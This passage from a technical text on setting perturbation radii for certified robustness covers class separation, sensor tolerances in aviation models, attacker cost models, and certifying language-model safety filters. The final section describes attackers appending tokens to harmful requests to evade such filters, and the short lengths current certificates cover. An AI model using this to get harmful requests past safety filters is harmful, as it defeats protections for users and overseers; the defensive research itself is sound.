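One option is to set the radius to half the class separation, the largest radius that every example could tolerate. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) did this for random noise in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. Three of the four researchers worked at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, and the team wanted a robustness measure that someone assessing a machine's risks could interpret without knowing in advance which disturbances to expect.

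They add uniform random noise to the test inputs, up to half the dataset's class separation, and compare the accuracy with that on the original inputs:

$$\text{MSCR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with noise} - \text{accuracy without noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}.$$

A minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR) of −10% means that the classifier loses a tenth of its accuracy when the noise is added. Siedel and colleagues call such a loss avoidable in theory, since the noise is never large enough to make examples with different labels overlap.

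The measure was tested on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.106 (27/255) and on 4,674 two-dimensional points with a radius of 0.004. On CIFAR-10, the test noise reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 91.7% to 59.3%, an MSCR of −35%. A network trained with noise of up to 0.07 lost almost no accuracy under the test noise, but its accuracy without noise was lower, at 88.6%.

The radius was much less useful as a guide to training. On the two-dimensional data, the highest accuracy came from training with noise of up to 0.007, nearly twice the test radius. On CIFAR-10 it came from training at 0.02, less than a fifth of the test radius, though the small gain over training without noise was not statistically significant. Training at half the separation would therefore have meant too little noise on the two-dimensional data and far too much on CIFAR-10. Accuracy declined gradually as the test noise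 grew, with no sudden drop beyond half the separation.

Siedel and colleagues suggest that most of the two-dimensional points are much farther from the other class than the closest two points of opposite classes are from each other, which would explain why extra noise did no harm. For CIFAR-10, they suspect that robustness at such a large radius is hard to learn in many dimensions. They also advise developers who know which disturbances to expect in an application to test with those.

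The choice of random noise matters if someone reuses the radius for certification. Uniform noise of up to 27/255 makes a CIFAR-10 image grainy, and a network can learn to classify the image despite the noise. A certificate at 27/255 would have to cover every change up to that size, including the changes of 25/255 that have reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

### The inputs that a dataset lacks

The conflict between the separation and human judgement arises because a dataset contains only some of the inputs that have a correct label. In the example with four points, suppose the task's specification assigns label A to inputs below 1.8 and label B to all others. The label-preserving radius of the point at 1 is then 0.8, but half the separation is 1.5. The nearest-neighbour classifier has a valid certificate at radius 1.4 for this point, yet it assigns A to the input 2.2, which lies within that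 ball and should be labelled B. Adding an example at 1.9 with label B would reduce half the separation to 0.45.

The same failure occurs with real data in MNIST. Half the ℓ∞ separation between its classes is 0.37, so a radius of 0.3 is well within the limit. But people read a different digit in 26% of the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand within that radius. The separation does not rule this out, because it means only that any two training digits with different labels differ by at least 0.737 in at least one pixel, as two pieces of handwriting almost always do.

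Collecting more digits of the same kind might not help. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST, whose digits are tidied and high-contrast, might not include their altered images. People can still label these images, and a deployed classifier may receive similar ones.

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a milder case. The class separation would allow a classifier to score 100% at this radius. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that a few attacked images clearly showed something other than their original label, and the classifier would have to keep the original label on those images to reach that score.

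Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, while their theorem covers every input that could occur. They argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about benchmark scores, but it doesn't help with choosing a radius, because a certificate also covers rare inputs and inputs that only an attacker would produce.

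One of their own control experiments suggests how little a large separation can mean. They gave every image a random label and measured again:

| Dataset | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Mean distance, true labels | Mean distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
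| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the smallest distances shrink when the labels are randomised, which shows that the true classes are farther apart than arbitrary groups of images. But half the CIFAR-10 separation with random labels is still 0.0625, about twice the usual radius of 8/255, so a dataset whose labels are unrelated to its images would pass the test at that radius. The mean distances hardly change except on MNIST. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs are spread so thinly across 3,072 dimensions that nearly every image is far from every other, whatever the labels.

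A small sample can make classes look further apart than they are, because adding examples can only lower the smallest distance between them or leave it unchanged. Risse and colleagues, who used 10,000 images, report 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.737 and 0.212 in the much larger training sets. A developer with little data might therefore conclude that a larger radius was safe.

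### Duplicates, label errors and a single minimum

The measured separation can also be far too small. If the same image appears twice with different labels, the smallest distance is zero, and so is the largest permissible radius. For example, Park and colleagues report a smallest distance of 0 under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. They also report an ℓ∞ distance of 0.067 for the same dataset, which is inconsistent with the zeros, because two images at distance 0 under one norm are identical and therefore at distance 0 under every norm.

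Yang and colleagues had the same problem. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another close pair contains an image that they describe as clearly mislabelled. Leaving out three of the 73,257 training images raised the separation from 0 to 0.094. They also left out three Restricted ImageNet images that appear under both cat and dog labels, and two very noisy images.

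These removals seem justified, but they show how much a few images can affect the result. Deleting a genuine borderline case would hide the kind of input that should limit the radius, so a person has to look at what both images in a close pair show and decide whether the pair is an error or a genuine case. The method therefore still needs some of the human judgement it was meant to replace.

Studies also differ in how they prepare the data. For Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues report a separation of 0.180 and Park and colleagues report 0.235. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) survey 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They note that there is no standard way to measure separation in a concrete dataset and that most of these papers test their ideas only on images.

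Even a clean measurement of the minimum separation describes only the closest pair, and a single radius low enough for that pair may be needlessly low for most other images. On CIFAR-10, the average training image is 0.479 away from the nearest image with another label, more than twice the minimum. Among the traffic signs, this distance can be nearly nine times as large for one image as for another under ℓ∞, and more than twenty times as large under ℓ2.

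Measuring a separate distance for each image fixes this but doesn't solve the problem of missing inputs. If the labels are correct, the distance to the nearest example with another label is at least as large as the label-preserving radius, because that example is an input whose correct label differs. It can be much larger, as it is for the altered digits. A radius greater than this distance is therefore too large, but a smaller radius may also be too large.

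Suppose a developer wants to certify a traffic-sign classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, so that the guarantee covers a brightness shift of that size. The closest pair of signs from different classes differs by 0.07. If a check confirms that both labels are right, no amount of training will produce valid certificates for both signs, because the ball around each contains the other. Reducing the radius to 8/255 removes this conflict, but the guarantee no longer covers the brightness shift. The developer has to measure the camera to find out whether such shifts occur.

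## Setting the radius from measurement error: aircraft systems and technical standards

A developer who has measured how far a sensor's readings can be from the true values can set the radius from that error instead of from a benchmark or a dataset. The radius is then a tolerance, as in other engineering specifications. This method assumes that nobody deliberately chooses the errors to make the model fail.

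### Adding up the errors

A hypothetical pressure sensor has a range of 0 to 500 kilopascals (kPa). Its calibration may be wrong by up to 2% of full scale, or 10 kPa. Temperature can shift a reading by up to another 1%, or 5 kPa, and electrical noise by up to 0.2%, or 1 kPa.

These errors have to be in the units of the model's input. If the software divides every pressure by 500, the errors become 0.02, 0.01 and 0.002. If it instead divides by the standard deviation of the training data, say 50 kPa, they become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02. Changing the scaling without updating the radius would make the radius wrong by a factor of ten.

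Engineers commonly combine such errors in one of two ways. Adding them gives 3.2% of full scale, or 16 kPa. Taking the root of the summed squares gives

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = \sqrt{5.04} \approx 2.2,$$

so 2.2% of full scale, or about 11 kPa.

The sum is a valid bound as long as no error exceeds its own limit, even if all three reach their limits at once and in the same direction. In statistics, the root of the summed squares is the exact rule for combining the standard deviations of independent errors. Applied to limits, it gives a smaller figure because independent errors rarely reach their limits together. The total can still exceed 2.2%, and does so about 7% of the time if each error is equally likely to take any value within its limits.

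That 7% is an average over many sensors, but each sensor's calibration error is the same in every reading. If a sensor's calibration is off by the full 2%, about 38% of its readings will fall outside the smaller radius.

The developer also has to know whether the quoted figures are limits or standard deviations. If 2%, 1% and 0.2% are standard deviations, the total error has a standard deviation of 2.2%, and a normally distributed error exceeds that about 32% of the time. Three standard deviations come to 6.7%, more than twice the simple sum.

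A certificate is a worst-case guarantee, so the sum suits it better. With the smaller radius, the proof holds for every reading in the ball, but only about 93% of readings fall inside it, so the guarantee becomes partly statistical.

The choice of radius also depends on the centre of the ball. If the developer recorded the test inputs with the same type of sensor, those inputs already contain measurement error. A ball of radius 16 kPa around a recorded reading always contains the true pressure, but it may not contain another sensor's reading, because two sensors' readings of the same pressure can differ by up to 32 kPa.

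### Which errors can occur together

The neighbourhood is an interval for one input and naturally a box for several, with separate limits for each input, such as 16 kPa for a pressure and 3 °C for a temperature. An ℓ∞ ball gives every input the same limit, so it matches this box only if the developer divides each input by its tolerance. The radius is then 1, and a certificate at that radius covers every combination of errors within the sensors' tolerances.

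A box is less suitable for a series of readings from one sensor. Suppose the model receives 20 pressure readings taken over ten seconds. A box of ±3.2% around them lets the first reading be 3.2% too high, the second 3.2% too low, and so on. The invented sensor can't produce this pattern, because most of its error comes from calibration and temperature, which hardly change in ten seconds. The error is the same at every time step at only two of the box's 2²⁰ (just over a million) corners.

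The difference is large for a model that looks for trends. A unit in the first layer multiplies each reading x_t by a weight w_t and adds up the results. If every reading is wrong by the same amount b, the total changes by the first of these two quantities. If each reading can be wrong by up to b in either direction, the total can change by the second:

$$\left|\sum_t w_t\right| b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t |w_t|\, b.$$

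A unit that subtracts the first reading from the last has weights of −1 and 1, so a constant error cancels out. Within the box, however, the difference can change by 6.4% of full scale, which a well-designed model might correctly treat as a real rise in pressure.

A closer description of the sensor separates the slow errors from the fast ones:

$$x'_t = x_t + b + n_t, \qquad |b| \le 3\%, \quad |n_t| \le 0.2\%.$$

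b is the same throughout the window, and n_t can differ at every step. The difference between two readings can now change by at most 0.4%. A certifier that accepts only boxes can still use this description. The developer adds a layer before the network to compute the 20 readings from b and the 20 values of n_t, then certifies a box over those 21 numbers. With interval bound propagation, the developer also has to merge the added layer with the network's first layer of weights. Otherwise the certifier computes bounds as if b could take a different value in each reading.

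The narrower description leaves out faults such as a loose connector, which can make readings jump. If the model has to withstand those, they belong in the list of errors from the beginning.

### How far the answer may move

A classifier's prediction has to stay the same throughout the radius. A regression model's output will nearly always change a little when its inputs change, so the developer has to set a second tolerance for the output. In both cases, the correct answer must also stay the same, or within that tolerance, throughout the radius. Otherwise, certification will require the model to behave wrongly.

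The pressure sensor might control a valve that must open above 400 kPa. A true pressure of 395 kPa can produce any reading from 379 to 411, and a true pressure of 405 kPa can produce any reading from 389 to 421. A reading of 400 could come from either, so no classifier whose only input is the reading can be right in both cases.

A smaller radius wouldn't cover the sensor's errors, so the engineers need a better sensor or a different requirement. If they accept that the valve may sometimes open early, they can have it open at any reading of 384 kPa or more. It will then always open when the actual pressure is 400 kPa and never when it is below 368 kPa.

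### The bearing-life estimator

Two aviation projects have applied certifiers to models that predict numbers. In the first, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment (*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, 2023). Maintenance staff on the ground would use the estimates.

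In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) turn the estimator's requirements into properties that a certifier can check. These include stability, which limits how far the estimate may move when the inputs change slightly, and monotonicity, which in general means that one quantity moves in only one direction as another increases. The requirements apply to all inputs, but the researchers checked them only around the points of the test dataset so that existing tools would run efficiently. They left a detailed study of how well these local checks represent the general requirements to future work. Their method combines abstract interpretation, the family of techniques that includes interval bound propagation, with simulations that search for violations.

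Collins Aerospace also submitted the estimator to an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three groups of properties:

| Property | What varies |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Changes of 5% to 40% to between 2 and 16 inputs |
| Monotonicity | Shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point |
| "If-then" | Input ranges of various widths, each with an expected range for the remaining life |

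The same sizes appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Neither description relates them to the errors of a bearing's sensors or specifies whether the 5% is of the current value or of the input's full range.

The spread from 5% to 40% makes more sense as a way to produce easy and hard test problems than as a range of sensor errors. Kirov and Rollini (2024) offer the properties in *Benchmark* to assess how widely applicable and how scalable verification tools are. The limit on the number of changed inputs also suits testing tools better than modeling sensor error. If the inputs are successive values from one sensor, a calibration error will shift all of them, not just 2 or 16.

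According to EASA, the project gave concrete evidence that formal methods can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. A maintenance engineer would instead want to know by how many hours the estimate can change when the sensors are within their tolerances. Answering that would require deriving the perturbation from the sensors, as with the pressure sensor.

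### Aircraft loads and a 5% box

In the second project, engineers who knew the application provided the perturbation size. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, studied a network that replaces a slow structural simulation at Airbus. The network predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads. Airlines often maintain a whole fleet as if every aircraft had a similar flight history. Fast stress estimates would let them base each aircraft's maintenance programme on the loads it has sustained.

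Ducoffe and colleagues let every input vary by up to 5% of its own value:

$$x'_j \in [\,x_j - 0.05\,|x_j|,\; x_j + 0.05\,|x_j|\,].$$

The output, a predicted stress in normalised units, may change by at most 1 if its original value is between −10 and 10, and by at most 5% of that value otherwise.

They explain that these numbers take account of safety requirements based on the expertise of the project's aircraft structure specialists. This is a better reason than most image benchmarks have. But they say they chose equal percentages for the input and output, and they don't derive the 5% from measured errors in the loads. They expect the specialists to refine the property later.

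For each of 1,000 points, they first attacked the network to find a violation. If the attack failed, they tried CROWN, a bound-propagation method equivalent to DeepPoly. If CROWN was inconclusive, they used an exact solver. The table gives the results for two versions of the network, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and one for 500.

| Training | Violation found by attack | Proved stable by CROWN | Proved stable by exact solver | Total time |
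|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 442 | 554 | 4 | 16.6 seconds |
| 500 epochs | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 seconds |

The exact solver alone took 267 and 1,091 seconds. No point remained undecided, so loose bounds can't explain the failures. The network violates the property at about 44% of the test points.

A point counts as unstable if even one of the 81 stresses crosses its limit, so this doesn't mean that it fails badly on all its outputs. In Ducoffe's presentation *Robustness Verification* (2024), about 40% of the outputs are problematic. For five of these, the team used a certifier in training separate networks, which lowered the attacks' success rate by 5–10% compared with the previous models.

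A violation can also occur when the network is correct. Suppose a stress equals one load minus 0.8 times another, and both loads are 100, so the stress is 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%. A perfect model would predict this increase and fail the test. Using equal percentages for the loads and the stress suits an error that scales all the loads together, since a 5% increase in both loads raises this stress by exactly 5%, but it doesn't suit a box in which each load can err in its own direction.

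The number of loads makes the problem worse. If all 216 contributed equally to a stress, the worst case over the box would be √216, or about 15, times the root of the summed squares. Loads that act on an aircraft during the same manoeuvre are related, so their errors may be too, and many corners of the box may represent combinations that never occur in flight.

The team could run the original simulation on the altered loads to find out how many violations are real errors, without needing human judges. Ducoffe and colleagues concluded that someone should investigate whether looser limits are feasible.

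The output limit also has an odd drop, from a permitted change of 1 at a predicted stress of 10 to 0.5 just above 10. It doesn't return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. The attacks succeeded mostly above 10 and almost never below, and the tighter limit may be part of the reason.

Finally, the test compares the network's predictions with one another, not with the simulation, so a prediction that is already 4% too high can rise by another 5% and still satisfy the property. The version trained for only two epochs passed about as often as the one trained for 500.

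### Percentages of zero

A neighbourhood defined as a percentage of the input has no width when the input is zero. In the stress study, inputs close to zero can therefore hardly vary, even though real sensors give wrong readings for small quantities too. Ducoffe and colleagues avoided this problem for outputs by allowing small stresses to change by a fixed amount, but they didn't do the same for inputs.

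Normalisation can move the problem to an unexpected place. Their percentages apply to normalised loads, and normalisation often means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. With an invented load that averages 200 kilonewtons (kN) and has a standard deviation of 50 kN, a 5% tolerance on the normalised value would work out as follows:

| Actual load | Normalised value | Permitted change, normalised | Permitted change, actual |
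|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kN | −4 | 0.20 | 10 kN |
| 100 kN | −2 | 0.10 | 5 kN |
| 190 kN | −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 kN |
| 200 kN | 0 | 0 | 0 kN |
| 250 kN | 1 | 0.05 | 2.5 kN |
| 300 kN | 2 | 0.10 | 5 kN |

The tolerance is zero at the most typical load and largest when there is no load. It's hard to think of a measuring device with errors like that. Whether this happened in the stress study depends on how the team normalised the loads, which they don't specify.

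A relative tolerance describes error proportional to the true value, such as the 2% error of an amplifier that multiplies every signal by 1.02 when it should leave it unchanged. Offsets, electrical noise and rounding have the same size at every value, so an absolute tolerance describes them better. Many instruments have both kinds of error, so a sensible limit in physical units for a value x is a + p|x|. With a = 2 kN and p = 1%, the tolerance is 2 kN at zero and 5 kN at 300 kN. The developer can then convert each limit into the model's normalised units.

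Using only a fixed tolerance can be just as misleading when the error is proportional to the reading. The pressure sensor's limit of 16 kPa is 4% of a 400 kPa reading but 80% of a 20 kPa reading. A fixed limit is right for that sensor because its data sheet gives the errors as fractions of full scale. For a sensor whose errors shrink with the reading, the same limit would be far too large at low pressures.

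### What the ISO/IEC standard asks for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, technical report 24029-1 (2021), gives an overview of ways to assess robustness. The second part, 24029-2, covers formal methods. It was published in 2023, following a draft for comment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022).

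The draft requires a stability criterion to "define at least the domain value space and output value space", so the developer has to state which inputs the criterion covers and which outputs are acceptable. The draft also recommends bounding the attributes that can vary, but its clauses on domains and stability contain numbers only as examples. In one example, the network must still recognise a car after a rotation of up to 5 degrees. In another, a face detector needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible.

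A developer can express stability as a check that the output's variation stays below a threshold over a chosen domain, or as a search for the largest stable domain. For a classifier and a norm ball, the radius of that largest domain is the critical epsilon. In either case, the draft recommends stability criteria for domains where the expected answers are known to be similar, either from the user or from a simulation. For the valve, a range of pressures around 400 kPa would not meet this condition. For the aircraft stresses, the original simulation could supply the expected answers.

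The draft also distinguishes a domain from a set of examples. A criterion has to hold throughout the domain, and proofs for boxes around 1,000 test points can't establish that unless the boxes cover the whole domain. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that they verified only a finite number of points.

This standard applies to both medical scanners and self-driving cars, so a single number for every system would make little sense. The draft notes that developers can define valid ranges more easily when each input has its own meaning, as in a collision-avoidance system. They can look up the tolerance of an altimeter, for example, but not that of a single pixel in a photograph.

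### Aviation guidance in 2026

Aviation bodies use some of the same words differently. The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlined the process when SAE's version was still numbered AS6983. In that outline, stability concerns changes around training points, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions engineers designed the system for. Most certificates with a perturbation radius would therefore count as evidence of stability. A model could be certified at every training point and still behave badly at the edge of its domain.

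EASA uses "robustness" more broadly. In *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project for the agency, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues (2024) note that EASA's guidelines include unusual and adversarial inputs, while ISO/IEC documents may define the term differently. They also distinguish perturbations of single pixels from those of objects, scenes or whole scenarios. Their three case studies have performance targets such as a word error rate of 10% for transcribing air traffic control and 95% accuracy for detecting aircraft damage. These targets limit output errors but don't determine how much background noise or change in lighting the system has to withstand, so a developer would have to measure those separately.

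Cofer proposed starting with simple networks that take a few numerical sensor inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, and leaving images for later. He thought this approach could support even the most safety-critical functions. Engineers can also derive a radius from measurement error most easily for these simple networks.

EASA is still developing its own rules. The agency published Issue 2 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. EASA's announcement (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

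*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities, summarises the agency's framework. The agency expects evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask applicants where that domain's boundaries are and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. The summary gives no perturbation sizes, which leaves the applicant to propose and defend them.

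EASA also wants assurance effort to match the safety risk. This could affect how an applicant combines sensor errors. A 7% chance that a reading falls outside the certified range might be acceptable if the model only suggests when to inspect a bearing and an engineer checks the suggestion. It would be much harder to justify for a model that steers an aircraft away from a collision.

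## Setting the radius from what an attacker can change: images, records and text

A sensor that exceeds its tolerance 7% of the time does so by chance. An attacker would look for exactly those cases, so an average over random errors gives no protection. The radius has to cover the largest change the attacker can make with the access and money available, and without being noticed if that matters. No data sheet lists this limit, and its unit depends on the kind of input.

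### Whether an attacker has to make small changes

Research on defending image classifiers usually assumes that the attacker receives an image at random and may alter it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this assumption in well over fifty papers and asked which real attackers it describes. They sorted attackers by what limits them:

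| Limit on the attacker | Example | Is there an original to measure from? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody must be able to see the change | None found | Yes |
| The content must survive | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | Yes |
| The input must not look suspicious | Passing face-recognition cameras while guards watch | No |
| The input must carry a payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run | No |
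| None | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | No |

A norm ball needs a centre, and the last three cases don't have one. A spammer who writes a message from scratch has no reason to keep it close to any earlier message.

The first row fits small norm balls best, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing product or system whose attackers were limited to invisible changes. An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it takes longer to detect, but can still make an obvious one if the subtle one fails. Many papers use the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

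When an attacker starts from an original and only has to preserve its content, a norm ball of any size poorly describes the changes they can make. Viewers of an illegal stream, for example, will put up with cropping, which changes nearly every pixel value. Even moving an MNIST digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is an ℓ∞ distance of about 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

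Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which was trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. They altered only the background, leaving every digit readable, and the network misclassified every altered digit. In any norm, a ball large enough to include these changes would also have contained digits of other classes, so the required radius was larger than the label-preserving radius. Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing models on families of changes that preserve the content, with some families left out of training. This tests changes that such an attacker might make, but it gives no certificate.

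An attacker who can choose the original input may not need to change it. A classifier with test errors already misclassifies some ordinary inputs, and a certificate around a correctly classified input doesn't help with those. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should count as making the system less secure.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate subsection. He argued that an ordinary test set may not reflect the conditions of use, and that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat. He concluded that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks. In an example reproduced in the paper, one robustly trained model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. A developer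 who accepts lower accuracy in exchange for a larger radius needs a similar estimate.

### Records: euros and years on the same scale

In tabular records, each column has its own unit. Developers often rescale all columns to run from 0 to 1, which hides the units but doesn't make the columns comparable. Suppose incomes in a lender's data span a range of €100,000 and ages span 80 years. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 then covers changes of up to €10,000 in income and eight years in age. An applicant may be able to misstate income, but the lender can read their age from an identity document.

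The income change that a radius allows also depends on which applicants are in the data. If one very rich applicant stretches the income range to €1,000,000, the same radius of 0.1 covers a change of €100,000.

Suppose the lender's checks would miss an overstatement of up to €15,000. A radius of 0.1 is then too small for income. It may also be too large for age, because the rules for a 25-year loan might treat a 60-year-old and a 68-year-old differently. Raising the radius to 0.15 would fix the income limit but extend the age limit to 12 years. The lender therefore needs a separate limit for each column and direction. Around a truthful record, the neighbourhood should let income rise by up to 0.15 but not fall, and should keep age fixed.

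As with the valve near 400 kPa, the same input can require different decisions. If the lender's minimum income is €40,000, a stated €45,000 could come from an honest applicant or from someone who earns €35,000, and the lender could use a payslip to tell them apart.

Categories cause another problem. If a developer codes ten occupations as equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1, neighbouring codes are 0.11 apart. A radius of 0.1 then allows no change of occupation, and a radius of 0.12 allows a change only to an adjacent occupation on the list. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, coded credit, census and fraud records this way and acknowledge that it distorts the distances between categories. They also state that, to their knowledge, researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset, and they propose using the success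 rate of attacks instead.

### A limit for every feature and direction

Security specialists often know which features an attacker can change cheaply. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use this knowledge to train models made of many decision trees. For each feature j, they replace the single radius with an interval

$$[\,x_j - l_j,\; x_j + h_j\,],$$

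where l_j and h_j limit how far an attacker can lower or raise the feature. A specialist rates the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high, and every rating has its own limit, expressed as a share of the feature's largest value.

They tested this on 25 features of links that spammers post on Twitter. An account's owner can easily send fewer tweets, but sending many more makes the account suspicious, so they rated the increase as medium difficulty. Reducing the geographical distance covered by a link's chain of redirections is expensive because the spammer would have to obtain servers close together, while increasing it costs almost nothing.

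The evaluation used a solver that finds the lowest-cost change that gets a message past the filter. The cost of that change is the critical epsilon, measured in cost instead of distance. In the cost function used below, a unit change to a negligible-, low- or medium-cost feature costs 1, 2 or 4, and the attacker can't change high-cost features at all. A cost of 0.1 therefore lets the attacker move one negligible-cost feature by a tenth of its range. The four numbers for each box are its limits for negligible-, low-, medium- and high-cost features, in that order.

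| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| One radius, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| One radius, 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| One radius, 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Box, 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| Box, 0.12 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Box, 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.08 / 0 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |

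Chen and colleagues emphasise that the second box made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training did. They also report that boxes beat the single radius on both accuracy and robustness. That is true of the first box compared with a radius of 0.03, but radii of 0.05 and 0.1 made evasion more expensive than any of the 19 boxes they tried, though they lost more accuracy. The single-radius models also used an older training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the box.

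Their ratings justify the shape of the box better than its size, because the ratings are relative and the researchers tuned the limits to balance accuracy against robustness. No calculation showed that a spammer could change a feature by 12% but not by 15%. The model trained with the largest box in the table was much easier to evade than those trained with smaller boxes.

Training with a box doesn't guarantee robustness inside it, either. For the second box, moving any one feature to its limit costs 0.12, so any evasion that costs less must lie inside the box. The lowest evasion cost per message averaged 0.106, so the model failed inside its training box for at least some messages.

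A box also allows all 25 features to reach their limits at once, while an attacker with a fixed amount of money has to choose which features to change and how far. A certificate for the whole box covers many combinations that this attacker can't afford, which makes it harder to obtain than necessary.

The attacker's goal can also reduce the set of errors that a certificate must rule out. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate and gains nothing from the opposite error. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) certifies only against errors that cause harm, which can give a larger radius for the same input. However, its costs measure the damage from an error, not the difficulty of changing a feature.

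### Text: one edit can reverse the meaning

For text, distance is usually a count of edited characters, replaced words or added tokens. This count is easy to understand, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing one letter turns "the transfer is now approved" into "the transfer is not approved". If a classifier has to tell approvals from refusals, the label-preserving radius of this sentence is one character, or one word. A certificate that covers even one arbitrary edit would require the classifier to give the edited sentence the wrong label. Many other edits, such as misspelling "transfer", leave the correct label unchanged.

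The number of possible texts also grows quickly with the number of words an attacker may replace. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an attacker can replace one word of a 20-word sentence in about a million ways and three words in more than 10¹⁷ ways. A certificate for three replacements has to cover all of them. Restricting the replacements to a list of synonyms would exclude most changes of meaning, but an attacker who can type freely isn't limited to the list.

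### Safety filters for language models

A safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a request to a language model is safe to answer. Someone who wants an answer to a harmful request has to keep the request in the prompt, which is a payload limit in Gilmer and colleagues' terms. Certificates for filters therefore often count tokens appended to the request instead of words replaced. Added text usually leaves the request harmful, so the label-preserving radius tends to be larger than for replacements. The required radius depends on how much text the system accepts, so a system that lets users add 1,000 tokens needs a radius of 1,000.

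The certified lengths are far shorter. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, tested a text-only version of randomized smoothing on the LLaVA-Guard filter. The method certified an average of 3.26 appended tokens, roughly two or three words. This average excludes inputs that none of the compared methods could certify.

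The method makes many noisy copies of the prompt. In each copy, every token in the positions where an attacker could add text has probability β of being replaced by a random one. The smoothed filter blocks the prompt if the share of copies judged unsafe exceeds a threshold τ. The certificate is a proof that this share stays above τ when the attacker appends any text of up to d tokens.

The proof weakens quickly with length because the noise has to hide all d appended tokens, which happens with probability β^d. At β = 0.25, this is 1.6% for three tokens, 0.1% for five and 0.0015% for eight. In a variant that replaces tokens with a blank marker, the guaranteed share of unsafe verdicts can't exceed β^d. With the threshold that Delattre and colleagues used, τ = 0.0046%, this variant can't certify more than seven tokens at β = 0.25, however good the filter is.

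Raising β extends the certificate but makes the prompts harder to judge. In a test of a combined text-and-image method, the average certified length rose from 3.07 tokens at β = 0.25 to 8.00 at β = 1, while the share of inputs with a certificate fell from 71% to 41%. At β = 1, the noise replaces every appended token, so none of the attacker's text reaches the filter. The certificate should then hold for practically any length, and 8 is probably the longest length tested. The filter would also miss a harmful request in those positions.

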